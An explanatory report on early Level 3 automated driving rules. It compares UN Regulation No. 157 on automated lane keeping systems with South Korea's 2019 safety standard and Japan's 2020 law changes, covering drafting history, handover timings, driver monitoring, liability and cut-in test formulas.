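# Early Level 3 driving rules in Japan and South Korea and UN Regulation No. 157

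## Level 3 driving and the drafting of the UN rule

UN Regulation No. 157 is the United Nations rule for approving cars that drive themselves in slow motorway traffic while a human stands ready to take over. It covers the Automated Lane Keeping System (ALKS), which steers, brakes and accelerates within one lane without driver input. WP.29, the UN forum in Geneva where countries agree on common vehicle regulations, adopted the rule on 24 June 2020, and it came into force on 22 January 2021. South Korea and Japan already had their own requirements by the time it was adopted. South Korea introduced its requirements in December 2019, and Japan's took effect on 1 April 2020. In November 2020, before the UN rule came into force, Japan approved the Honda Legend, the first production car approved for Level 3 driving.

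The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which hosts WP.29, called Regulation No. 157 the first binding international regulation on "Level 3" automation, as Inquirer Technology's *Countries agree on regulations for automated driving* reported at the time. In June 2026, WP.29 adopted global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

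### Levels 2, 3 and 4 in one traffic jam

The levels come from J3016, a standard from the engineering body SAE International that grades driving automation from 0 to 5. The three that matter here are easiest to tell apart in a single situation, such as a car following a lorry on a motorway at 40 km/h.

With Level 2 assistance, the car steers and keeps its distance, but the driver must watch the road throughout. If a crate slides off a lorry ahead, the driver must spot it and brake if the car does not. A later UN rule for such systems, Regulation No. 171 (available on EUR-Lex), treats them as driver assistance and leaves responsibility with the driver.

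Level 3 means automation in which the system does all the driving under set conditions and the human must take over when asked. In a traffic jam, for example, the driver can switch the system on and stop watching the traffic, as far as national traffic law allows. The system must detect obstacles, such as a crate on the road, and brake for them. If a collision is imminent, it performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking hard or steering around the obstacle. If roadworks appear ahead, or the jam clears and traffic moves faster than the system is allowed to drive, the system issues a transition demand, a warning that the driver must take over. Regulation No. 157 requires the car's screens to stop showing anything unrelated to driving when this happens. The system keeps driving while it waits for the driver. If the driver does not respond, it performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, slowing to a stop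 with the hazard lights on.

At Level 4, the person behind the wheel does not have to respond to a request to take over and could sleep throughout. The system handles the end of the jam itself, as it did the crate. If it meets something outside its operating conditions (the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which it may drive), it brings the car to a safe stop on its own.

An ALKS car can stop itself, but it is Level 3 rather than Level 4 because its design relies on a driver who is present and able to respond. The original text, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), requires the car to keep checking that the driver is. If the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than one second, the car issues a transition demand. If the handover fails, the car stops without the driver. Macau Business' *UN adopts 1st intl regulation for level 3 automation in heavy vehicles* reports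 a similar definition from UNECE, in which the driver sits in the driver's seat without driving and can step in when prompted.

### How a car model becomes legal to sell

Many countries require type approval, the official approval of a vehicle model before sale. Japan's version is called type designation. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022) sets out the procedure for ALKS. The manufacturer applies with a description of the model and documents explaining the system's basic design and how it connects to the rest of the car. It also submits a representative vehicle to a technical service, which conducts the tests. If the model meets the requirements, the approval authority must approve it and assign it a number. Every car of that model then carries a mark with a circled E and the number of the country that approved it. The authority must also notify the other countries applying the regulation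 when it grants, refuses or withdraws an approval.

South Korea instead uses manufacturer self-certification. The manufacturer declares, on its own responsibility, that a model meets the national safety standards and puts it on sale without prior approval. The government checks cars afterwards and can order a recall. So even when the technical requirement is the same in both countries, only Japan requires its ministry to be satisfied that a model meets it before the first car is sold.

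The 1958 Agreement, the treaty to which Regulation No. 157 is annexed, links the national systems. A country that applies a UN regulation under the treaty recognises approvals granted by other countries that apply it, so a lane keeping system approved in Germany does not need a second approval in Japan. Japan and South Korea both belong to the treaty, so South Korea accepts UN approvals from abroad even though it uses self-certification at home. Recognition covers only the vehicle. The regulation leaves rules on driver behaviour to each country, so an approved car could enter a country where the law still required the driver to watch the road. Japan changed its statutes partly for that reason.

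Self-certifying countries outside the treaty also took part in the drafting. Canada filed comments on self-certification in April 2019. Canada and the United Kingdom also proposed wording on sensor range in two versions, one for the 1958 Agreement and one for a parallel 1998 treaty that sets common technical rules without mutual recognition. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions*, part of an online archive of WP.29 documents, includes both papers in its session list.

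### The drafting, 2018 to 2021

WP.29 votes on texts that its working parties prepare, and the working parties leave much of the writing to informal expert groups. ALKS went to the group on automatically commanded steering functions (ACSF), which had spent the preceding years on driver assistance under UN Regulation No. 79, the steering rule. In *Status report on WP.29 activities related to Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020), François Guichard, secretary of the working party on automated vehicles, dates that regulation's coverage of Level 2 functions to November 2017.

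In January 2018 the group met in Japan, and in February it asked its parent body, the working party on brakes and running gear (GRRF), how to proceed. The unresolved issue was B2, the experts' category for lane keeping over long stretches without driver input. GRRF decided to treat it first as Level 3 or 4 automation and only afterwards as Level 2, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *ACSF* (2018). GRRF expected a draft within nine months, but the group needed about two years.

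The parent body changed during drafting, when WP.29 dissolved GRRF in June 2018 and created GRVA, the working party on automated and connected vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles (GRVA)*.

By the end of January 2019 the group reported consensus on much of the substance: when the driver may activate the system, how the car checks that the driver is present, and how transition demands, minimum risk manoeuvres and emergency manoeuvres fit together. GlobalAutoRegs' *Status report of the ACSF informal group* (2019) also describes unresolved issues. An active system might ignore some driver inputs, such as an accidental knock on the steering wheel, and the group wanted to discuss this with WP.1, the UN forum for road traffic rules. The chair of GRVA passed on a concern that a minimum risk manoeuvre should not automatically end with the car stopped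 in a live lane. Spain asked how an authority approving a model could verify that the system would work only on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Germany suggested inspecting the system's maps. OICA, the international association of car manufacturers, objected that maps were only one possible technical solution and that regulating them would dictate design.

In June 2019 GRVA set up new expert groups for the wider field of automated driving. It agreed that they should not disrupt the ACSF group's work and that meetings should be timed so that the ACSF group's leaders could finish it. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposed terms of reference for a Validation Methods for Automated Driving (VMAD)* (2019) gives the details.

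Drafting sped up from November 2019. The ACSF group met in Barcelona on 18–20 November, and the competing papers there included a German draft, a European Commission proposal and a Japanese paper setting out requirements with justifications. The documents in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* end with a new set of draft technical requirements dated 7 December. Several more revisions followed in January 2020.

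The text that reached GRVA on 10 February still had empty sections, reserved for the groups working on validation and data recording. During the week, GRVA merged those groups' contributions and argued over the formula for cars cutting in ahead and over which events the data recorder should store. The third revision became the basis for its work in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020). On 3–4 March GRVA went through the text again, with the secretary producing a new version after each half-day, and approved the fourth revision for a vote in June. The chair regretted that there had been no time for a British proposal and one from AVERE, the European electric vehicle association, and GRVA put both off until September. GRVA also decided, according to GlobalAutoRegs, to keep collecting data for the model of the competent and careful driver, although the approved text already used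 that modelled driver's ability to avoid a crash as the benchmark for the system.

WP.29 voted on the regulation by web conference on 24 June 2020. According to GlobalAutoRegs, 42 of the 43 treaty parties present voted in favour and one abstained. The United Nations (2020) notified the parties of the text on 22 July. Under the treaty's procedure, they then had six months to object, and the regulation took effect on 22 January 2021 for all parties that had not done so. UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 157* lists 54 parties, including Japan and South Korea, that have applied it since that date.

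### What the original text covered

The regulation applied only to passenger cars travelling at up to 60 km/h on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In practice, this meant traffic jams on divided motorways. The introduction to the April 2020 proposal, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Proposal for a new UN regulation on uniform provisions* (2020), calls these limits "a first step".

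The rule was restricted to passenger cars more because of the deadline than for safety. According to an industry proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), the experts agreed to the restriction so that they could deliver on time. OICA had warned in June 2019 that manufacturers would not accept it in the longer term. WP.29 later extended the rule to heavy vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment in force since January 2023 raised the speed limit to 130 km/h.

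### Japan's posts and South Korea's papers

The day after the vote, Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, listed the posts Japan held in a press release announcing the first international standard for Level 3, *自動運行装置（レベル３）に係る国際基準が初めて成立しました* (2020). Onoda of the National Traffic Safety and Environment Laboratory was vice-chair of GRVA. Morimoto, a ministry official, co-chaired the ACSF group, and Niikuni of the same laboratory as Onoda co-chaired the group on cybersecurity. Japan also co-chaired the groups on validation and on data recording. These groups' work filled the empty sections in February 2020, so Japan co-chaired every expert group writing part of the ALKS text. An expert from Germany was secretary of the ACSF group and presented its draft to GRVA.

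Besides co-chairing meetings, Japan submitted papers of its own. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 157* and its 2020 counterpart list ten ALKS papers that Japan submitted alone between April 2019 and February 2020, covering general requirements, test specifications, thresholds for the cut-in test and data recording. MLIT claims that Japan led the discussion. Japan's co-chairing posts and papers make that believable, though Germany, France, the European Commission and the industry associations were just as active in drafting.

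South Korea played a smaller part, through its Ministry of Land, Infrastructure and Transport (MOLIT) and the state vehicle test institute KATRI, and held none of the posts that MLIT lists. It had already proposed changes to the steering rule in November 2015, and the chair asked Germany to consider them for the next draft, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Korea proposal for ACSF amendments to UN R79 based upon document ACSF-03-16* (2015) shows. In May 2017 the group met in Seoul, where KATRI presented a paper on how far back a car's sensors must reach before it changes lanes. Guichard names South Korea, France and Germany as countries that ran tests under the steering rule and suggested better procedures. The proposal, the paper and the tests all concerned driver assistance rather than Level 3.

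The lists contain four Korean papers on ALKS itself from before the vote. The first, a joint paper by Korea and KATRI from April 2019, dealt with the minimum safety distance to the vehicle ahead. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automatically Commanded Steering Functions* covers the Brussels meeting that began on 30 July. The other three papers went to that meeting: Korean comments on a working draft, a KATRI paper on minimum following distance and another on how to verify that the driver is available. The next Korean paper dates from September 2020, after adoption, and concerns a proposal to add lane changes.

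Both of KATRI's subjects appear in the regulation. The minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, which grows from 1.0 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h. At 60 km/h, the top speed, the minimum distance is 26.7 metres. An undated entry on GlobalAutoRegs describes Korean input on following distance that also used seconds. This suggests Korean influence but does not establish that the formula or the figures were Korean, since other delegations were working on the same paragraphs. South Korea also filed no ALKS papers between the Brussels meeting and the vote, the months in which it completed its national standard. The UN rule's later influence on South Korea is easier to document. IGARR's *South Korea* (2022) describes amendments to bring the Korean requirements into line with the UN text.

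| Date | Who | Step |
|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | UN | GRRF gives priority to lane keeping at Level 3 or 4 |
| January 2019 | UN | ACSF group reports consensus on activation, driver presence and handover |
| April and July 2019 | South Korea | Korea and KATRI submit four papers on ALKS |
| December 2019 | South Korea | MOLIT introduces national Level 3 requirements |
| 4 March 2020 | UN | GRVA approves the ALKS draft |
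| 1 April 2020 | Japan | National Level 3 standard takes effect |
| 24 June 2020 | UN | WP.29 adopts Regulation No. 157 |
| November 2020 | Japan | MLIT approves the Honda Legend |
| 22 January 2021 | UN, Japan, South Korea | Regulation No. 157 enters into force and applies in both countries |

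## South Korea's 2019 safety standard compared with the UN text

On 31 December 2019 MOLIT added Level 3 requirements to an existing set of ministerial rules, the Rules on the Performance and Standards of Automobiles and Automobile Parts, which are the technical rules under South Korea's Motor Vehicle Management Act. The amendment's new Level 2 provisions took effect the next day and its Level 3 provisions on 1 July 2020, according to *Recent trends in regulations on autonomous vehicles in Korea*, by the Korean lawyers Lee, Yi and colleagues.

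The amendment divided automated driving systems into partial (Level 3), conditional full (Level 4) and full (Level 5), as the law firm Shin & Kim explained in a note of 7 January 2020. It set technical requirements only for Level 3. Manufacturers had to specify where their system could operate safely, though Lee and colleagues point out that no rule required them to give buyers this information.

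MOLIT announced the amendment on 5 January 2020 as the world's first safety standard for Level 3 cars. Lee reported in *From July, Autonomous Vehicles Will Be Available for Purchase* that the ministry expected sales could begin that summer. Germany had already amended its Road Traffic Act in June 2017 to let drivers turn their attention from the traffic while a highly automated system drove. The German act listed in general terms what such a car must be able to do, but left the technical detail to international rules and EU approvals. MOLIT's claim therefore holds for a national technical standard against which a manufacturer could build a Level 3 car, but not for Level 3 legislation in general.

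### One drive under the two texts

The fullest English account of the Korean requirements is MOLIT's press release, reproduced in Telematics Wire's *Safety Standards for Level 3 Automated Vehicles Announced by Korea*. It is a summary, so it may omit details of the rules.

To start the system in Korea, the driver must act deliberately, for example by holding a button for a set time, pressing it twice or pressing two buttons at once. The system must be working normally and ready to hand back control, and the road must be closed to pedestrians and cyclists. Regulation No. 157 also requires a deliberate action to start the system, but it gives those three examples only for switching it off, when an accidental press could leave nobody driving. At switch-off, the car must also make sure that the driver has control of the steering. The UN list of starting conditions is longer than the one in MOLIT's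 summary and includes a fastened seat belt, a working data recorder, a successful self-check and a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Both texts require the system to monitor the driver while it is driving. The Korean criteria include use of the controls within the previous 30 seconds, deliberate movements of the head and body, and eyes that have not closed during the last 4 seconds. The UN text requires at least two signs that the driver is available, each detected within the last 30 seconds. The manufacturer chooses the signs, such as blinking or use of the controls, and must justify the choice with evidence. If the system cannot confirm two signs, it immediately warns the driver and issues a transition demand after at most 15 seconds of warning.

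At those outer limits, a car travelling at 60 km/h could cover 500 metres before warning a driver who had fallen asleep, and another 250 metres before demanding a takeover. With a 4-second limit on closed eyes, the car would cover 67 metres. A UN-approved car may react just as quickly, but the regulation does not require it to.

If the driver is awake as the car approaches its motorway exit, the Korean system must issue the transition demand 15 seconds beforehand. The UN text sets no number of seconds but requires the demand early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver never responds. For unexpected roadworks or bad weather, both texts require a demand as soon as the system detects the problem. Both also require a visual signal together with sound, vibration or both. The UN text further requires the demand to become more insistent within 4 seconds and, in a moving car, to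 include a warning the driver can feel.

The texts differ on what counts as taking over. Under the Korean standard, the demand ends when the driver uses the steering wheel or a pedal. Under Regulation No. 157, pressing the brake without holding the wheel does not switch the system off, so the demand continues.

If the driver has not responded after 10 seconds, the Korean system begins the minimum risk manoeuvre, normally within its lane. The UN text normally requires a wait of at least 10 seconds but sets no maximum. The car may begin at once if there is a severe failure. Braking should normally stay at or below 4 m/s², well short of an emergency stop. After the car has stopped, both texts require the system to stay off until the driver restarts the vehicle, which MOLIT says is meant to prevent misuse. MOLIT's summary also allows a car that can change lanes to move onto the hard shoulder,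 whereas the original UN regulation had no provisions for lane changes.

Both texts allow full braking and evasive steering in an emergency manoeuvre. The UN text also defines a collision as imminent if braking at less than 5 m/s² cannot prevent it. Under the Korean standard, a car stopped by such a manoeuvre must stay there with its automated driving system off, whereas under the UN text the system keeps operating and may drive off again by itself.

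Both texts also set a minimum following distance that depends on speed. The UN minimum is 15.6 metres at 40 km/h and never falls below 2 metres. If another car cuts in, the system must restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless it has to perform an emergency manoeuvre. According to GlobalAutoRegs, South Korea's expert told GRVA in February 2021 that traffic rules governed the time gaps. That makes it less likely that the figures came from the paper KATRI submitted in 2019.

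MOLIT required backups in case of failure, such as redundant components that can take over from broken ones. The UN text focuses on what the system must do, which is to check itself continuously, manage any failure and immediately ask the driver to take over if the failure affects its operation.

### What South Korea took from the UN drafts

MOLIT credited its standard to research projects it had commissioned, including work on how drivers take back control, and to the discussions at WP.29. Lee and colleagues likewise trace the details to talks in WP.29's working parties, and also to UN Regulation No. 79, the steering rule.

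The dates show that South Korea could have borrowed from drafts of the UN text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal for the ALKS UN Regulation* (2019) lists a European Commission draft dated 18 November 2019, six weeks before the Korean amendment, and links that draft to an existing base document for a low-speed regulation.

The wording is better evidence of a common source. MOLIT's English summary and the final UN text describe the minimum risk manoeuvre in almost the same words. They also share the three examples of deliberate input, the sentence on following distance and the rule that the car should not stop during a transition demand unless the situation requires it. The substance matches too, so a translator's borrowing of UN phrases would not fully explain the similarity. These provisions very probably came from the common UN draft.

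The origin of the fixed 15-second warning and the 4-second limit on closed eyes is less certain. Neither is in the final UN requirements, so they could have come from an earlier draft or from MOLIT's own research.

### The handover in metres

The effect of a fixed warning time depends on speed. At 60 km/h a car travels 16.7 metres per second, so a demand issued 15 seconds before an exit comes 250 metres before it. If the driver does nothing for 10 seconds, the car travels 167 metres. Braking at 4 m/s² then takes another 35 metres, and the car stops 49 metres short of the exit.

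For a speed *v* in metres per second and a braking rate *a*, the margin is

15*v* − 10*v* − *v*²/2*a* = 5*v* − *v*²/2*a*

The first term grows in proportion to speed and the second in proportion to the square of speed. The table's figures are for a car that holds its speed for the full 10 seconds and then brakes at a constant rate. A minus sign means the car stops beyond the exit.

| Speed | Distance in 15 s | Distance in 10 s | Braking at 4 m/s² | Margin at 4 m/s² | Margin at 2 m/s² |
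|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 250 m | 167 m | 35 m | 49 m | 14 m |
| 100 km/h | 417 m | 278 m | 96 m | 42 m | −54 m |
| 130 km/h | 542 m | 361 m | 163 m | 18 m | −145 m |

Fifteen seconds is enough at speeds up to 144 km/h if the vehicle brakes at 4 m/s², but only up to 72 km/h if it brakes at 2 m/s², which would be easier for following traffic to react to. Both texts let the system slow down while it waits for the driver, which would increase the margin.

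The warning time the UN text requires varies with speed and braking rate. At 60 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², the demand must come about 12 seconds before the exit, which is less warning than the Korean standard gives. At 130 km/h, with braking at 2 m/s², it must come 19 seconds before. The UN approach suits faster cars better, while the Korean number is easier for drivers to learn and inspectors to check.

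### Speed and the debate over 130 km/h

South Korea's MOLIT tied the maximum speed to the distance at which the car's sensors can detect objects, rather than announcing a single top speed. Its summary includes no figures. The principle is that a car should be able to stop within the distance it can sense. Because braking distance grows with the square of speed, doubling the speed requires about four times the sensing range, ignoring reaction time.

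The UN text also tied maximum speed to sensor range, but added a fixed limit of 60 km/h. The system must set its maximum speed according to its sensors and the conditions, and the manufacturer must declare a forward range of at least 46 metres. A car braking at 5 m/s² from 60 km/h stops in 28 metres, which leaves 18 metres, or 1.1 seconds of travel, to detect an obstacle and react. From 130 km/h, the braking distance alone would be 130 metres.

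Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and adding provisions for lane changes at GRVA's session of 21–25 September 2020, three months after WP.29 adopted the regulation. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs lists South Korea among the delegations that were "rather supportive", along with China, the United Kingdom, the European Commission and several European countries. These delegations offered technical comments, but the report gives no reason specific to South Korea. South Korea's own standard already linked speed to sensor range, so a higher UN limit would have fitted it well.

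Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals, citing the framework document in which WP.29 had set the priorities for GRVA's work on automation. Their recorded objection concerned the order of work, not the safety of 130 km/h. Switzerland objected to the speed itself. It was revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h, so it called the increase counterproductive.

GRVA referred the dispute to the committee that coordinates WP.29's work. By February 2021 a special interest group was working on the amendments, and Japan supported it. The Japanese expert called the timetable ambitious and asked for enough time to discuss technical issues and coordinate with the groups on automated driving requirements and validation. The American expert wanted to separate the speed increase and emergency lane changes from lane changes made for convenience, which he considered a task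 for another group.

WP.29 adopted the higher limit in June 2022, in an amendment that also covered lane changes, minimum risk manoeuvres and emergency vehicles, as GlobalAutoRegs records. Faster systems had to be able to change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, according to a November 2022 paper from Japan's transport ministry, MLIT. In the same paper, the ministry planned to add the new requirements to Japan's national standard in January 2023.

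### The 2022 proposal to follow the UN text

MOLIT published its own proposed revision on 26 May 2022, shortly before that vote. The proposal covered most of the differences between the two texts, according to IGARR, a research institute for vehicle regulation. It would change how drivers switch the system on and off, when the transition demand begins, and how the minimum risk and emergency manoeuvres work. It would also simplify the criteria for driver availability, change how the rules express following distance and strengthen the requirements for sensor range.

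The changes would apply only to new vehicle types, from July 2022 at the earliest. IGARR expected them to reduce development work for manufacturers, who could otherwise face two sets of requirements for one system.

The date when MOLIT put the proposal into force is less clear. In the official 2023 *Government Status Report of Republic of Korea*, Jun lists major amendments from October 2022 on emergency braking and collision safety but does not mention Level 3. According to Jun, about 91 per cent of Korean vehicle standards were in line with UN rules by March 2023.

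### Missing test methods

In January 2020 South Korea had requirements for a Level 3 car but no official methods for testing one. MOLIT promised to issue the methods in separate implementing rules before July. After the standard took effect, Lee and colleagues reported that the test standards still did not exist and that they expected confusion.

The lack of published test methods was a practical problem for manufacturers because they certified their own cars. Jun notes that a company faced fines and corrective measures if a later government test found that its car did not comply. The company could not know how the government would measure, for example, whether a driver's eyes had been closed for 4 seconds. The implementing rules were hard to use even for established technology. *A Study on Improvement Scheme for Korea's Motor Vehicle Safety Standards* (김, 2022) describes a complicated structure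 in which different test items have the same or similar names.

### Insurance and the date of legal use

South Korea next amended its motor accident compensation law in April 2020, with effect from October. The owner's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from the manufacturer if a defect caused the damage. Manufacturers must fit a device that records the system's operation, owners must keep the data for a year, and a committee under MOLIT investigates accidents. Lee and colleagues objected that the law still gave no clear guidance on who was ultimately liable.

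Twelve insurers prepared to sell policies for commercial automated vehicles from the end of September 2020, at premiums about 3.7 per cent higher than for ordinary commercial vehicles. *Insurance Companies to Begin Offering Policies for Autonomous Vehicles in September* (2020), from South Korea's financial regulator, the FSC, states that the safety standard and the compensation law together gave commercial Level 3 cars a legal basis from October.

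In April 2022, Kim's *Commercialization of Autonomous Vehicles Imminent... South Korea Must Accelerate Regulatory Improvements* reported that the Korea Economic Research Institute had complained that the country allowed automated cars to operate only temporarily. This appears to contradict MOLIT's promise of sales from July 2020.

MOLIT's standard was part of vehicle law, so it let a manufacturer certify and sell a Level 3 car but did not release the person behind the wheel from a driver's duties under traffic law. In a 2020 bulletin published by Chambers, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee warned that, despite the reports of sales by July, existing law would not permit everyday driving without intermittent intervention by the driver. A temporary permit allowed testing on public roads, but only about 100 vehicles received one between 2016 and 2020, according to Lee and colleagues.

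An amendment to the Road Traffic Act, in force from 20 April 2022, changed drivers' duties. The bans on using a mobile phone and watching video no longer apply while the system drives. When the system asks the driver to take over, the driver must do so immediately or risk a fine of up to 200,000 won. Shin & Kim describe the amendment as a basis for selling Level 3 cars in South Korea. It also met one of the research institute's demands by relaxing the driver's duty of attention during automated driving.

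A manufacturer could therefore sell a compliant car from July 2020, but its owner could not make ordinary use of the Level 3 function until April 2022. No such car was on sale even then. In September 2022 the government still hoped for a first launch by the end of the year, according to IoT World Today's *Government to overhaul existing transportation systems, set up safety standards* (2022). In October 2023 the law firm Hwawoo still described the automated cars on the market as Level 2.

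## Japan's 2020 law changes and the safety test in the UN text

In 2019 Japan amended one statute on vehicles and another on drivers, and the parts that made Level 3 driving lawful took effect together on 1 April 2020. Japan therefore avoided the gap South Korea had between when Level 3 cars could legally be sold and when drivers could legally use the system.

### A device defined by its conditions

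In May 2019, Japan amended the Road Transport Vehicle Act, the basis of its vehicle safety standards, to add the "automated driving device" to the equipment those standards cover. According to Japanese Law Translation's *Act Partially Amending the Road Transport Vehicle Act*, the device operates a car through a program and can replace all of the driver's perception, prediction, judgement and operation. It needs this ability only under the conditions that the transport minister sets for each device. The definition also includes a recorder of the device's operation.

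In Japan, the manufacturer applies with a description of the places, weather and speeds in which the system can drive. If the minister finds that the system meets the safety standard under those conditions, they become its legal operating conditions. A system that can replace the driver only in motorway traffic jams therefore qualifies if the minister limits its use to them. Regulation No. 157 instead set the same road type and top speed for every car.

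The amendment also required companies to get permission to modify a device's software over a telecommunications link after sale if a faulty modification could make the car breach the safety standards. NALTEC, the state agency for vehicle technology, carries out the technical review. The permission requirement took effect later, on 23 November 2020, according to *Efforts of Road Transport Bureau, MLIT For the Realization of Automated Driving* (Tada, 2020). The amendment also required workshops to be certified to repair or replace sensors such as cameras and radar, and manufacturers to give them the necessary technical information.

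### The human is still the driver

The Road Traffic Act, as amended in June 2019, counts using an automated driving device as driving, so the person behind the wheel is still legally the driver. The police describe the consequences in *Police Efforts toward Realization of Automated Driving*, a presentation for SIP-adus, Japan's government research programme on automated driving.

The device can carry out some of the driver's duties, such as obeying signals and speed limits and keeping a safe distance. A driver who uses the device properly fulfils these duties through it, but is still responsible for them. The bans on talking on a hand-held phone and on watching a screen continuously do not apply during proper use, because the driver does not have to monitor the car constantly. The ban on drunk driving still applies, because the driver may have to take over. The driver also keeps the duties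 that the device cannot perform, such as helping injured people, showing a licence to the police and putting out a warning triangle.

Proper use means that the car is within its operating conditions and the driver is ready to act. If the device fails or the conditions no longer hold, the driver must notice immediately and be able to take over reliably. A driver could therefore make a phone call but could hardly take a nap. It is less clear how far a driver would be held responsible if the device broke the speed limit while apparently working normally, since the driver is responsible for the speed but need not keep watching it.

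The driver must also make sure that the recorder stores the required data. A police officer who doubts that the car is properly maintained can ask to see the records. A driver who breaches the driver's duties faces up to three months' imprisonment or a fine of up to 50,000 yen. The administrative penalties are two penalty points and 9,000 yen. The same penalties apply to a defective recorder.

### The March 2020 standard

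MLIT published the technical standard on 31 March 2020, the day before the new law took effect. The automated driving device must not endanger the people in the car or other traffic within its operating conditions, and it must not operate outside them. It must warn the driver before the conditions end and keep driving safely until the driver takes over, or stop safely if the driver does not. MLIT also required driver monitoring and protection against unauthorised access to the car's systems.

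The recorder must log when the device switches on and off, when it starts a takeover warning and when the driver becomes unable to respond. It must be able to hold six months of records or 2,500 events. MLIT also asked manufacturers to put a sticker on the back of the car identifying it as an automated vehicle.

Those storage limits are the only performance figures in MLIT's summary. The summary otherwise describes the results a system must achieve and leaves much of the assessment to the review of each model. Unlike South Korea's rules, it gives no handover times.

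### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

No system can avoid every crash, so a rule against endangering traffic needs a limit. MLIT had proposed one on 12 September 2018, in a guideline meant to help manufacturers of Level 3 and 4 cars until international rules existed. The guideline's goal was a society with no injury accidents caused by automated driving systems, but it required only that a system, within its operating conditions, not cause injury accidents that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable.

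WP.29 used almost the same test in its 2019 framework document on automated vehicles, but only for accidents resulting in injury or death. The ALKS regulation then extended it to "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable", which includes crashes that only damage a vehicle. The regulation also requires the system to avoid a collision whenever it can do so safely without causing another, and the car to stop after any collision it can detect.

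The Japan Automobile Manufacturers Association's *Automated Driving Safety Evaluation Framework* (2026), the carmakers' guide to applying the test, treats whether a crash is foreseeable and whether it is preventable as separate questions. If a crash is both, the system has failed. If it is foreseeable but physically unavoidable, the system should limit the harm. If it is preventable but unforeseeable, developers should learn from it for later systems. Crashes that are neither foreseeable nor preventable are a matter for insurance and other social protection.

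MLIT's guideline is the earliest of these documents, so the UN wording may have originated in Japan. This is not certain, because "reasonably foreseeable" was already a common phrase in product safety law. Japan's role in defining "preventable" is better documented.

### Who proposed what on cut-ins

In a cut-in, a slower car moves into the lane just ahead. Whether the following car can avoid a crash depends on how late the slower car moves over and how quickly the following car reacts, so the drafters had to decide how quick a reaction to require.

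Japan wanted approval to rest on traffic scenarios drawn from real data. According to SIP-adus' *Automated Driving Safety Assurance*, Japan was proposing such a framework to the UN group on validation methods, in which traffic measurements would determine which situations counted as foreseeable. As a practical reason for using scenarios, the carmakers' association cites an estimate that proving a system safe by mileage alone, at 95 per cent confidence, would take about 11 billion miles of driving, and developers would have to repeat the testing after each modification.

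The ACSF group received competing papers on testing in January 2020. France and Germany submitted draft requirements, a matrix of tests and test protocols. Japan commented on the test annex on 22 January and proposed performance thresholds for the cut-in test the next day. OICA, for the carmakers, and CLEPA, for European parts suppliers, responded to proposed braking thresholds. Japan proposed further amendments on 30 January in its *Proposal for amendments to the draft ALKS UN Regulation* (2020). The GlobalAutoRegs index lists Japan's cut-in proposal but does not give the threshold figures.

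GRVA took up the argument in February. Germany presented its reasons for the cut-in requirements on the 10th. Two days later, OICA filed a paper on when a system should have to avoid a car cutting in, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Working Party on Automated and Connected Vehicles* (2020). GRVA referred to OICA's paper when discussing the terms of the cut-in formula. The session report does not give either side's reasoning, so the formula cannot be credited to Germany or to industry.

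Japan also presented a draft appendix on critical traffic scenarios at that session. Russia's expert asked for a clearer relationship between these scenarios and the requirements in the main text. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission's expert wanted the two to use consistent parameters. By March, the proposed appendix based its performance criteria on the responses of a "driver model". OICA and CLEPA asked for clearer provisions on cut-ins and on pedestrians crossing the road.

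The adopted text contains both approaches. A formula in the main text covers a defined type of cut-in. In situations that the main text does not specify, the system must minimise risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, with the appendix as guidance. That division partly answered Russia's question. GRVA decided to keep collecting data on the driver model partly so that approval authorities could report their experience to the validation group.

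There is good evidence that Japan contributed to the driver model. Japan's expert presented the draft appendix, and *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2025) refers readers to the Japanese carmakers' framework for the background to the model and its values. The first edition of that framework appeared in October 2020, four months after the UN vote, so it does not show who wrote the appendix.

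### The competent and careful driver

The model is a short set of rules for a simulated driver who can brake but cannot steer away. The driver treats the other car's movement as normal wandering until its centre is more than 0.375 metres from the middle of its own lane. From that point, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, a total of 1.15 seconds.

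The driver then brakes only if the time to collision (the gap between the cars divided by their closing speed) is below 2 seconds. Braking reaches 7.6 m/s² after 0.6 seconds, which is close to an emergency stop on a dry road.

The formula in the main text measures from a later point, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres beyond the lane marking. The other car must hold a steady, lower speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The system must then avoid a collision if the time to collision (TTC) satisfies

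TTC > *v*/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v* is the closing speed in metres per second. This is equivalent to a delay of 0.35 seconds followed by constant braking at 6 m/s².

If an ALKS car is travelling at 60 km/h and a car in the next lane at 40 km/h, the closing speed is 20 km/h, or 5.6 metres per second. The formula then gives 0.46 + 0.35 = 0.81 seconds, so the system must avoid a collision if the gap at the measuring point is more than 4.5 metres.

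The table shows how the simulated driver responds to the same cut-in. It assumes a 3.5-metre lane and a 1.8-metre-wide car that starts in the middle of its lane and moves sideways at 1 metre per second. The car is 12 metres ahead when the driver's clock starts.

| Time | Event | Gap | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Other car leaves its normal wandering zone | 12.0 m | 2.2 s |
| 0.78 s | Its tyre reaches the formula's measuring point | 7.7 m | 1.4 s |
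| 1.15 s | Simulated driver starts braking | 5.6 m | 1.0 s |
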